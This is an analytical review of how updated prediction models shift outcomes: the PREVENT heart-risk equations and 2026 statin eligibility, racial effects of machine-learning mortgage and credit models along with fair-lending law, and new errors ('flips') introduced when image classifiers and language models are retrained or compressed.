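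The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Diao and colleagues called for a review of the thresholds but did not call for keeping the PCE. Grant, Ndumele and Martin defended PREVENT, which Ndumele helped to develop, in an editorial quoted in HCPLive's *PREVENT Equations Could Result in 100,000 CVD Events by Reducing Statin, Antihypertensive*. They agreed, however, that future guidelines would need to find the best thresholds for it.

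### Changing the equations and the threshold together

In one sentence of the recommendation printed in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), the guideline committee tells doctors to use PREVENT and defines new risk categories to go with it. Khan and Eaton explain that a statin is now "recommended" from a ten-year risk of 5% and "reasonable" from 3%. The first is a class 1 recommendation, the strongest grade, and the second is a weaker class 2 recommendation, which calls for a discussion with the patient.

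The committee did not simply convert the old threshold to PREVENT's scale. HCPLive (2025) reported an analysis in which 4% under PREVENT matched 7.5% under the PCE, while epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) gives 3% as the rough equivalent. No single figure can be exact, because the gap between the two models' estimates varies from person to person. In the 2024 analysis, PREVENT's risk estimates were about 53% of the PCE's for people in their forties and 39% for people in their seventies. At those ratios, 7.5% under the PCE corresponds to about 4.0% for the younger group and 2.9% for the older one.

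*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the threshold. With PREVENT and the old 7.5% threshold, 10.4 million fewer adults would receive or be recommended statins. Lowering the threshold to 5% would add back 7.4 million, for a net decrease of 3.0 million.

The split depends on the order of the two steps. Diao and colleagues also report that 77.5 million adults qualified with the PCE at 7.5% and 86.2 million with the PCE at 5%, so the calculation can start with the threshold instead:

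| Order of the changes | Effect of new equations | Effect of lower threshold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations first | −10.4 million | +7.4 million | −3.0 million |
| Threshold first | −11.7 million | +8.7 million | −3.0 million |

More people lose their recommendation when the equations are switched at a threshold of 5% than at 7.5%, because more people have risks close to 5%. Neither order of changing the equations and the threshold is the correct one. The first row matches the situation doctors faced between 2023 and 2026, when they had new equations and old thresholds. Only the net figure describes the guideline's overall effect.

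### Why the estimates differ

The earlier estimate of 14.3 million and the later 10.4 million both come from applying the new equations at the old threshold, and many of the same researchers produced both. Diao and colleagues do not reconcile the two estimates, but their methods suggest several reasons for the difference.

The 2024 analysis applied the risk threshold only up to age 75, as the old guideline did. The 2026 analysis applied PREVENT up to age 79, so people aged 76 to 79 who newly qualified offset part of the loss. This group adds 2.1 million people at the 5% threshold, and most of them would probably also qualify at 7.5%, because risk is high at that age.

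The later analysis also gave people with chronic kidney disease or HIV an automatic recommendation under both guidelines, although this was new in 2026. Because these people could not lose the recommendation through a lower predicted risk, the loss from the new equations looks smaller than it would have been under the 2018 rules.

The samples differed as well. The 2024 study used data up to March 2020 from 7,765 people who had fasted before their blood test, and scaled the results to 187 million adults. The 2026 study used data up to 2023 from 24,199 people, and scaled the results to 180 million. The smaller adult population would by itself reduce 14.3 million to about 13.8 million. Fasting seems to have mattered little, since the net loss in 2026 was 2.7 million among those who had fasted and 3.0 million in the full sample.

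### Who gained and who lost

The net loss of 3.0 million combines a loss of 5.3 million among people aged 40 to 75, whom the old rules covered, with a gain of 2.3 million among people outside that range. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each group receiving or recommended statins. The second column includes only class 1 recommendations, and the third adds class 2.

| Group | Class 1 only | Class 1 and 2 |
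|---|---|---|
| All adults aged 30–79 | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Black adults | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White adults | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic adults | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian adults | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Aged 50–59 | −6.0 | +19.7 |
| Aged 60–69 | −5.0 | +3.3 |
| Aged 76–79 | +34.6 | +34.6 |

Under class 1, the guideline moves recommendations from people in their fifties and sixties to people in their late seventies. This shift is questionable because older patients are more prone to side effects and may benefit less. Diao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which statins clearly prevented heart attacks and strokes between the ages of 65 and 75 but had a weaker effect after 75.

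Black adults lose most under class 1 and gain least under class 2. A likely cause is the removal of race, because the PCE gave Black patients a higher risk than White patients with the same measurements. The PREVENT developers' own tests, as Diao and colleagues reported in 2024, showed that the new equations underestimated risk more for Black adults than for White adults. The calibration slopes were 1.26 and 1.06, where a slope above 1 means that observed risk rises faster than predicted risk. The loss for Black adults may therefore not simply correct an error in the PCE. The projection of additional heart attacks and strokes, which was about equal for Black and White adults, used PREVENT's risk estimates and so may be too low for Black adults.

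The committee addressed a similar concern about people with HIV without changing the equations. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* warned that PREVENT might underestimate their risk and leave many without a statin. The 2026 guideline recommends treatment for people with HIV aged 40 to 75 regardless of the risk PREVENT predicts.

Including class 2 changes the overall effect from a loss of 3.0 million to a gain of 20.8 million. Most of the gain comes from a new rule that a statin is reasonable for anyone aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of 10% or more. Most people aged 40 to 59 meet that condition, and nearly 80% of people in their fifties now qualify for a statin under at least one criterion. The federal survey has no 30-year outcomes, so Diao and colleagues could not check the accuracy of the equation behind this expansion.

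Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, counted everyone who qualified under the full guideline and also found a large increase, from 39.8% of adults to 54.3%. They contrast this with the 2025 blood pressure guideline, which adopted PREVENT with an adjusted threshold, kept otherwise similar rules, and hardly changed the number of people eligible for treatment. Adopting a new model can therefore increase, reduce or barely change the number of people who qualify for treatment, depending on the rules adopted with it.

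### Risk with or without treatment

Lee and colleagues found that PREVENT fitted their cohort as a whole. They then divided the cohort into people who filled at least one statin prescription during the ten years and people who filled none. The table shows the percentage who had a heart attack or stroke in each band of PREVENT risk.

| PREVENT risk | Average prediction | Everyone | No statins | Statins |
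|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1 | 5.2 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
| 10% or more | 12.0 | 11.6 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

(The paper prints 8.2% where the table has 9.2%, but 8.2% lies outside its own confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.9%, and the event counts imply 9.2%.)

PREVENT fits well overall because its errors for people who took statins and people who did not offset each other. In the 5% to 7.5% risk band, the about 7,400 people who took no statins had more events than PREVENT predicted, while the about 20,900 who took them had fewer. The PCE predicted risk more accurately for people not taking statins. Among those with a PCE risk of 5% to 7.5%, the average prediction was 6.1% and the observed rate was 6.2%, although the PCE still overestimated risk in the highest band.

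A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. Lee and colleagues point out that PREVENT's developers did not fully account for statins that people took during follow-up. The model's input for statin use does not solve this, because it records only whether a patient takes a statin at the time of the assessment. If many people in the data later start treatment, their lower event rates reduce the predictions, and a new patient with the same measurements may appear to be at too low a risk to need the drug. In a population where everyone at high risk took an effective statin, a model could be perfectly calibrated and still lead doctors not to treat the patients who would benefit most.

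Lee and colleagues conclude that relying on PREVENT alone could lead to undertreatment. But their comparison exaggerates the problem because they grouped people by whether they took statins after 2013. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year had only two years to fill a prescription, while someone who stayed well had ten, so early events accumulate in the group without statins. The gap between the groups is also too wide for the drug to explain. In the 5% to 7.5% risk band, people who took statins had 59% fewer events, while the trials suggest a reduction of about 25%. Only one in nine statin users took them for more than 80% of the follow-up.

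A rough correction that avoids comparing the two groups assumes that statins prevented a quarter of the events their users would otherwise have had, and adds those events back. Without statins, the risk across everyone in a band would then have been about 6.2% where PREVENT predicted 6.1%, 9.6% where it predicted 8.6%, and 13.8% where it predicted 12.0%. On these figures, PREVENT underestimates untreated risk for people at higher risk by 10% to 13% of the corrected figure, rather than by a third.

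The PCE still overestimate risk after the same correction. In their highest band, the untreated risk would be about 9.5%, against a prediction of 16.8%. For that prediction to be right, statins would have to prevent two thirds of heart attacks and strokes, even though most users took them for only part of the time. The developers used data from before statins were common, but heart disease was also more common then, so the PCE do not describe the risk of untreated patients today either.

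Lee and colleagues would like a model that estimates a patient's risk without treatment and then the risk with it. Developers who judge models by the C-statistic have little reason to build one. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* reports that adding statin use to a risk model did not improve discrimination, and concludes that such models do not need to include it. That may be right for ranking patients, but a doctor who compares a patient's risk with a 5% threshold also needs to know whether that risk assumes treatment.

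## Subgroup effects when machine learning replaces a simpler credit model

The new heart equations affected Black and White adults differently, probably in part because their developers removed race from the inputs. American lenders are not allowed to use race in a credit model, but replacing one race-blind model with another can still raise predicted risks for some groups and lower them for others. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) measured this effect for a lender that switches to machine learning from logistic regression, the traditional way to predict default.

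The researchers linked two sets of American records, one with borrowers' race and income and the other with loan terms and repayments. The combined data covered 9.4 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They counted borrowers as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. Fewer than one in a hundred did.

Logistic regression gives each characteristic its own effect on the odds of default and combines the effects. Fuster and colleagues used a fairly flexible version, which divides credit scores, incomes and loan-to-value ratios into narrow bands with a separate effect for each. The candidate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A tree sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions, so the effect of a low credit score can depend on income. Neither model used race. Both learned from 70% of the loans, and these are the results on the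 other 30%:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| Precision score | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| R² (variation in defaults explained) | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Brier score (mean squared error, lower is better) | 0.00715 | 0.00711 |

The random forest was better on all four measures. It ranked about 65 more pairs correctly in every 10,000, and it raised R² by 14%, though from a very low base. A lender that judged the update by any of these numbers would approve it.

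### Predicted risks, approvals and interest rates

The random forest predicted a lower risk than logistic regression for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the Stone Centre's summary of the research, *Predictably unequal?*. Fuster and colleagues prove that the best predictions from a more flexible method have the same average as the old ones but are more spread out, so if some borrowers' predicted risks fall, others' must rise.

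The random forest changes which borrowers look risky, and therefore who gets a loan and at what interest rate. This is different from a loss of accuracy for a subgroup, because the random forest may well predict default more accurately for Black borrowers too.

The records contain actual defaults and actual interest rates, but not what lenders would have done with a random forest. To estimate that, Fuster and colleagues built a model of a mortgage market in which competition drives expected profit to zero. For a loan of size L, the lender looks for the interest rate R at which

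(1 − P) × (1 + R) × L + P × (amount recovered after default) = (1 + ρ) × L,

where P is the borrower's predicted chance of default and ρ is the lender's cost of funds. P itself rises with R, because a more expensive loan is harder to repay. If no rate satisfies the equation, the lender refuses the loan. The table shows the approval rates this produces, and the average interest rate for each group in percentage points above or below the market average.

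| Group | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | Rate, logistic regression | Rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

Every figure in this table is simulated. The data cover only borrowers who received a mortgage, so no lender recorded the 77.7% approval rate, and the simulation excludes applicants whom lenders rejected.

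With the random forest, approvals rise in every group, and the approval gap between Black and White borrowers narrows from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. But the gap in interest rates widens from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, this adds about $90 a year to the difference in interest between a typical Black borrower and a typical White borrower. Rates also vary more within each group, with the largest increase among Black borrowers.

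The average rate is misleading here because the two models approve different people. Black and Hispanic borrowers who get a loan only under the random forest pay about 1.00 point above the market average. For those who get a loan under both models, the average barely changes, from 0.04 points below the market average to 0.03 below. Much of the increase in Black and Hispanic borrowers' average rate therefore comes from people who would otherwise have had no mortgage, and many of them might prefer an expensive loan to none. But the gap also widens among borrowers approved under both models, because the average rate for White and Asian borrowers in that group falls by about 0.02 points.

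### Flexibility and triangulation

A more flexible model could produce these differences in two ways. It might capture real patterns in the permitted variables that the old model could not represent, which Fuster and colleagues call flexibility. Or it might use those variables to infer who is Black or Hispanic, which they call triangulation.

Suppose half of a lender's borrowers belong to group A and half to group B. One variable takes extreme values, very low or very high, for 80% of group B and 20% of group A. Borrowers default equally often at both extremes, so a model that can only fit a straight line shows no trend and predicts a 3.5% default risk for everyone. A flexible model predicts 4.4% for borrowers with extreme values and 2.6% for those with moderate values. Group B's average predicted risk rises to about 4.0% and group A's falls to about 3.0%.

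These predictions could be right because extreme values are risky for anyone, in which case the improvement comes from flexibility. But the model would make the same predictions if the variable had no effect on default, and group B defaulted 5% of the time and group A 2% for reasons missing from the data. An extreme value would then suggest that a borrower belongs to group B, and a member of group A with an extreme value would get a predicted risk of 4.4%, more than double the true 2%.

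To distinguish triangulation from flexibility, Fuster and colleagues added race to the old model. In the example, if the flexible model gains only through triangulation, adding each borrower's group to the old model would reduce its squared error by more than switching models does. If extreme values are themselves risky, adding the group would reduce the error only about a third as much as switching. In the mortgage data, adding race and switching to the random forest together raised AUC. Race accounted for about 6% of that gain if added first and about 10% if added last. Fuster and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from flexibility.

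The conclusion is less certain for the unequal effects than for accuracy. The test divides up only the gain in accuracy, and a little triangulation could explain a larger share of the rise in Black borrowers' predicted risks. When Fuster and colleagues let the effect of race vary with the other variables, race accounted for about 31% of the gain in the precision score. The random forest was also better than logistic regression at identifying Black and Hispanic borrowers from the permitted variables, with R² rising from 0.062 to 0.081, although AUC rose only from 0.749 to 0.753.

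### Less informative credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that better algorithms do not make credit predictions equally reliable for everyone, because much of the difference in reliability comes from the data. They studied VantageScore 3.0, the predecessor of the score that Fannie Mae now accepts, using credit records from TransUnion. The records let them check whether rejected mortgage applicants, whom the mortgage files leave out, later fell 90 days behind on other debts such as credit cards and car loans.

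The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Blattner and Nelson inferred minority status from names and addresses. AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have such thin files. Such differences in credit files explained roughly half of the gap in AUC, and the rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for minority and low-income applicants, perhaps because their earnings are more volatile.

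They then trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using logistic regression, a random forest and another machine learning method. The gap barely changed when they gave each group a separate model or weighted both groups equally in training. The law bars lenders from using a separate model for each race, but the experiment shows that lifting that restriction would do little to narrow the gap. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow it either.

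An uninformative score hurts good borrowers in particular, because a sensible lender gives it less weight. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, the lender's estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness combines the score with the average for the applicant's group. With a single score, the estimate is

w × (score) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = V / (V + N).

If a group's average creditworthiness is zero, the lender estimates an applicant's creditworthiness by multiplying the score by w = V/(V + N), where V is the variance of true creditworthiness in the group and N is the variance of the noise in the score. If V is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, w is 0.80 and the lender treats a score of 2 as 1.6. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise for minority applicants has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for others. With a standard deviation of 1.1, w falls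 to 0.45 and the lender treats the same score as 0.9. If the lender approves everyone whose estimated creditworthiness is above 0.5, it approves 29% of the group with the more accurate score and 23% of the group with the noisier one, although both groups are equally creditworthy.

In the full simulation of the American mortgage market, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making the score equally accurate for both groups raised minority approvals by 8 points, about half the approval gap. Almost half of that gain came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. The size of this effect depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the AUC gap between the groups does not. A lender that reports one AUC for everyone will not see the AUC gap, and replacing the algorithm without improving the data will probably not remove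 it.

### Searching among models of similar accuracy

Ranking a creditworthy applicant below a defaulter lowers AUC by the same amount whether the applicant is Black or White. Two models can therefore have the same AUC and approve very different people, and a lender that keeps the model with the highest AUC may overlook one that is almost as accurate and has a smaller racial gap in approvals.

Upstart, an American lending platform, let outsiders look for such a model. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor and test its lending model, which uses unusual data such as where an applicant went to college. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four reports.

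The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no evidence that individual variables were standing in for race. Its test could not detect combinations of variables that did so inside the model, which is how a random forest might infer race. It also found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than White applicants by a significant margin. It measured this gap without adjusting for creditworthiness and treated it as a reason to look for alternatives, not as proof of discrimination.

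A common measure of such gaps is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. The monitor recommended a search whenever the ratio fell below 0.90. In Fuster and colleagues' simulation, the ratio for Black and White borrowers is 0.86 with logistic regression and 0.87 with the random forest, so either model would trigger a search.

To find alternatives, the monitor, Relman Colfax, tried different settings and combinations of variables. It would not recommend a model that was meaningfully less accurate overall, created a significant new gap for another protected group, or was much less accurate for one group than for another. It found a model that would have reduced the gap for Black applicants, but did not finish checking that model's accuracy for each group. By then Upstart had updated its own model, so Relman Colfax recommended using the same method on future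 updates rather than adopting that alternative.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not its definition of "meaningfully less accurate". The monitor calculated a range of uncertainty around the existing model's accuracy and proposed accepting any alternative whose measured accuracy fell within it. Upstart instead calculated the uncertainty in the difference between the two models' accuracy.

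Upstart's method is better for finding out whether accuracy has fallen. Suppose the existing model has an AUC of 0.800, with a 95% interval from 0.790 to 0.810, and the alternative has 0.794. The alternative is inside the interval, but both models were facing the same borrowers, and an unusually difficult sample lowers both scores. If the correlation between their sampling errors is 0.95, the margin of error on the difference is only

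0.010 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.003,

so the loss of 0.006 is real.

The monitor's reply that a real loss can be too small to matter is also true, but its interval does not measure what matters to the business. With four times as many test cases, the interval would narrow to 0.795–0.805, and the same alternative would fail even though neither model had changed. A lender with little data could therefore give up more accuracy than a lender with a lot.

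Fixing the acceptable loss in advance avoids this problem. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already do this, and that a lender might use the same limit at which it rebuilds a model, such as a 5% deterioration. A lender that tolerates a 5% decline in an existing model can hardly argue that a smaller loss makes a fairer alternative unacceptable. Upstart argues that its position is different because it depends on money from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

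The choice of metric affected the dispute too. Upstart's model predicts both default and early repayment, which costs investors interest. The monitor found its alternative essentially indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone. It also warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to match the existing model exactly, because they have already tuned that model to score as highly as possible on the chosen metric.

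Upstart developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities while the first is being trained and adjusts the training to reduce them. Upstart said this could substantially narrow approval gaps, but the monitor did not check the claim. Citing the method's cost, Upstart planned to use it on approval gaps only when the adverse impact ratio was below 0.80, and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90.

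### US law in 2026

The monitor's approach followed the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a policy can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate if it disproportionately harms a protected group and a less harmful alternative would serve the same legitimate business need. The Upstart dispute was partly about whether a court would regard a slightly less accurate model as serving that need.

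The federal position has since changed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in all kinds of lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. According to the consumer advocates at NCLC, Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing the test from 21 July, and it now holds that the Act does not cover unintentional effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

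A regulator's reading of a statute does not bind the courts, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's. When the rule came out, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted lawsuits from states and consumer groups that could take years to resolve.

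The rule keeps the ban on intentional discrimination, so lenders still may not use race or a close substitute for it in a model. It also leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged (KPMG, 2026). Mortgage lenders can therefore still face disparate impact claims under that Act, but it generally does not cover personal loans like those Upstart arranges. For those loans, a lender that ignores a fairer model of similar accuracy now faces less risk under federal law, though California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules.

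## New errors from more accurate classifiers

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, just as two credit models can have the same AUC and approve different people. An update that raises accuracy may therefore still introduce many errors. In the earlier example, the update corrected 400 errors and introduced 300 new ones.

### Corrections minus new errors

Let a be the share of cases that both models get right. Let n be the negative flip rate (incumbent right, candidate wrong) and p the positive flip rate (incumbent wrong, candidate right), both as shares of all cases. The incumbent's accuracy is a + n and the candidate's is a + p, so

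change in accuracy = (a + p) − (a + n) = p − n.

The change in accuracy therefore determines only the difference between p and n. Every negative flip is an error by the candidate, so n can be anything up to the candidate's error rate. An update that raises accuracy from 85% to 86% could introduce anywhere from 0 to 14 new errors per 100 cases. If the two models' errors were independent, it would introduce about 12 (0.85 × 0.14 = 0.119).

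To decide whether the corrections outweigh the new errors, a team can set a weight w, the harm of one new error relative to the benefit of one correction. The update does more good than harm if p/n, the number of corrections per new error, is greater than w. Judging by accuracy alone is equivalent to setting w to 1.

### Image classifiers

Yan and colleagues measured flips on ImageNet, a set of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. They replaced ResNet-18, an 18-layer neural network, with the 50-layer ResNet-50. The error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of all images were negative flips. By the formula above, 9.28% were positive flips, or about 1.9 corrections per new error. Even the much bigger step from AlexNet, an early network, to the 152-layer ResNet-152 introduced errors on about 3% of images.

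The new design is not the main cause of the new errors. Yan and colleagues also compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

Retraining ResNet-18 gave a negative flip rate of 6.44%, higher than the rate for switching to ResNet-50. But ResNet-50 makes fewer errors of any kind, which lowers its rate. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate that unrelated errors would produce. The result is 30% for retraining and 27% for switching, so the new design caused no more disagreement than a new random start.

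Much simpler models also make new errors. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of logistic regression models on the same credit-risk data, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 70.5%. The second model in each pair misclassified an average of 5.5% of the cases the first had classified correctly, and about 22% of its errors were new.

### Noisy data and chained systems

Teams often update a model by adding training data that nobody has checked carefully. To test the effect, Srivastava and colleagues simulated the text-recognition model from the expense-receipt example. They trained the first version on 4,960 images of single characters and the second on 24,800. In the second set, they mislabelled a quarter of the examples in two easily confused pairs, "i" with "l" and "o" with zero.

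Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but it fell from 89% to 10% on the digit zero and from 77% to 17% on the lower-case "l". It also fell from 79% to 21% on the capital "Z", whose labels the researchers had not changed. The software must read both zeros correctly to match "G00gle" against the list of fake names. If errors on the two zeros are independent, the chance of reading both correctly falls from 0.89² ≈ 79% to 0.10² = 1%.

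A table of accuracy for each character would have exposed the problem, but only because the errors fell on particular characters. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then retrained it on a larger set in which they reversed many of the labels on reviews containing the word "comedy". When they reversed between 40% and 47% of those labels, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. At 47%, comedies made up 59.5% of the new errors, compared with 20% when the labels were clean. Someone who read the new errors could have noticed the pattern without thinking of comedies in advance.

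These experiments show that overall accuracy can improve even when an update causes a concentrated set of new errors, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers added the noise themselves and aimed it at particular groups, and the test set for film reviews had only 400 examples.

### People who know when to trust the incumbent

Bansal and colleagues chose an abstract game for their experiment so that nobody could draw on earlier experience. The game's payoffs explain why workers could do worse with an 85% accurate model than with the 80% accurate model they knew. Suppose a worker earns one point for accepting a correct verdict and loses four for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knows exactly where the 80% model fails accepts only its correct verdicts and earns 80 points per 100 objects, not counting any points from objects the worker judges alone.

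Suppose that all 15 of the new model's errors fall on objects where this worker trusts it. The worker accepts its verdicts on the same 80 objects as before, 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns 65 − 60 = 5 points. If all 15 errors had instead been among the 20 old ones, the worker would still earn 80 points, and 85 after learning about the five corrections. A worker who had never learned the pattern and accepted every verdict would go from 0 points to 25 with either version of the 85% model.

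The loss is greatest for people who have learned the most about the current model, and it grows with the penalty for accepting a wrong verdict. If that penalty were one point instead of four, the expert's score would fall only to 50. A doctor may also catch some of the new errors, because doctors know things about patients that the workers could not know about abstract objects.

### Compressed language models

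Companies often compress a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They usually justify the change by showing that accuracy has barely moved. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested such compression on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. Compressing the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 from 16 bits to 4 lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, but 6.49% of its answers switched between right and wrong, with about 3.3% becoming wrong and 3.2% becoming right.

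Random damage can correct almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain that a model is less confident in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance is more likely to change them. In this case, 14.4% of wrong answers changed, compared with 6.1% of right ones. These changed wrong answers made up about 6.7% of all questions. Answers to 3.2% of all questions went from wrong to right, so nearly half of the changed wrong answers were corrected. Random guessing among the other three options would have corrected a third of them.

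Dutta and colleagues regard flips as a warning that a model has changed, which may or may not matter for a given use.

New correct answers often offset new errors in the accuracy score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The share of questions whose result changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

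Flips also make a small difference in accuracy hard to measure. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model were 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, with flips on 17.66% of them. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.1766 / 1,000), or 1.3 points, more than twice the difference. In five of eight such comparisons, changing only the sample of text used to tune the compression reversed the ranking of the two methods.

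### New versions of language models

Unlike a compressed model, which should keep the original's answers, a new version should change at least the wrong ones. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, found that updates also introduced many errors. The researchers adapted Llama 1 and Llama 2 to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. Accuracy rose from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2. Llama 2 corrected Llama 1's answers on 10.44% of questions but got 10.27% wrong that Llama 1 had answered correctly.

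Sheng and Lu measured later updates to open models of seven to nine billion parameters. This table shows their results on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The corrections come from the flip formula and are approximate because the published accuracy changes are rounded.

| Update | Accuracy change (points) | New errors | Corrections | Corrections per new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
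| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 | 259 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +1.8 | 234 | 288 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | +2.1 | 365 | 428 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +8.2 | 274 | 520 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 217 | 643 | 3.0 |

The number of new errors varies much less than the change in accuracy. For a user who minds a new error one and a half times as much as a missed correction, the first three updates do more harm than good.

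These are small models, and the test is hard for them. Before the updates, they answered between 28% and 42% of the questions correctly, without first reasoning in writing. Qwen 2.5 already solved about 90% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, and Qwen 3 got only 31 of those 1,196 solved problems wrong, or 2.6%. Today's strongest models have much less room for new errors on tests like these, because the negative flip rate cannot exceed the updated model's error rate.

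### Flips that come from chance

Some flips would appear even without an update. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, proposes measuring how many by rerunning the unchanged model with its inputs in a different order or in batches of a different size. Many language models also generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

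To separate real changes from this kind of noise, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. The test covered two of the updates in the table, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3. For Llama, 83 of the 329 changes seen in a single run, about a quarter, did not count as reliable over ten runs.

Cacioli counted a shift of at least two answers in ten as a reliable change, which is a low standard. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly would shift that much about half the time with no update. But most of the changes were larger. About 300 questions for Llama and 470 for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten, in either direction. An unchanged model would shift that far on at most about one question in nine. If we leave out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, chance could therefore explain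 only about 110 of the Llama changes and 75 of the Qwen changes.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels and found that the number of questions on which Qwen got worse was within the range that shuffling could produce. But swapping the labels only turns a loss into a gain of the same size, so the test can show whether gains outnumber losses but not whether the losses are noise.

The random weights at the start of training decide which photographs a copy of ResNet-152 gets wrong, but once deployed, that copy gets the same photographs wrong every time. Its users have to deal with those errors whatever caused them.

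### Training a candidate to agree with the incumbent

One way to reduce new errors is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, imitates the incumbent most closely where the incumbent is right:

1. Run the incumbent on every training image. Save its score for each category, and note whether its top choice is correct.
2. Train the candidate with the usual penalty for giving the wrong label.
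3. Add a second penalty for each image, equal to [α + β × (1 if the incumbent is right, 0 if not)] × D, where D is the distance between the two models' scores.

Yan and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 5, so a departure from the incumbent is penalized six times as heavily on images the incumbent gets right as on images it gets wrong. The table compares this weighting with ordinary training and two alternatives for the move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50. The corrections again come from the flip formula.

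| Method | Candidate's error rate | New errors | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Extra weight on images the incumbent got right | 24.41% | 3.78% | 9.61% |
| Focal distillation | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% |
| Ensembles | 22.20% | 1.64% | 5.51% |

Compared with ordinary training, focal distillation avoids new errors on 1.99% of images but misses corrections on 2.46%. It is worth using if a new error does at least 1.24 times as much harm as a correction does good.

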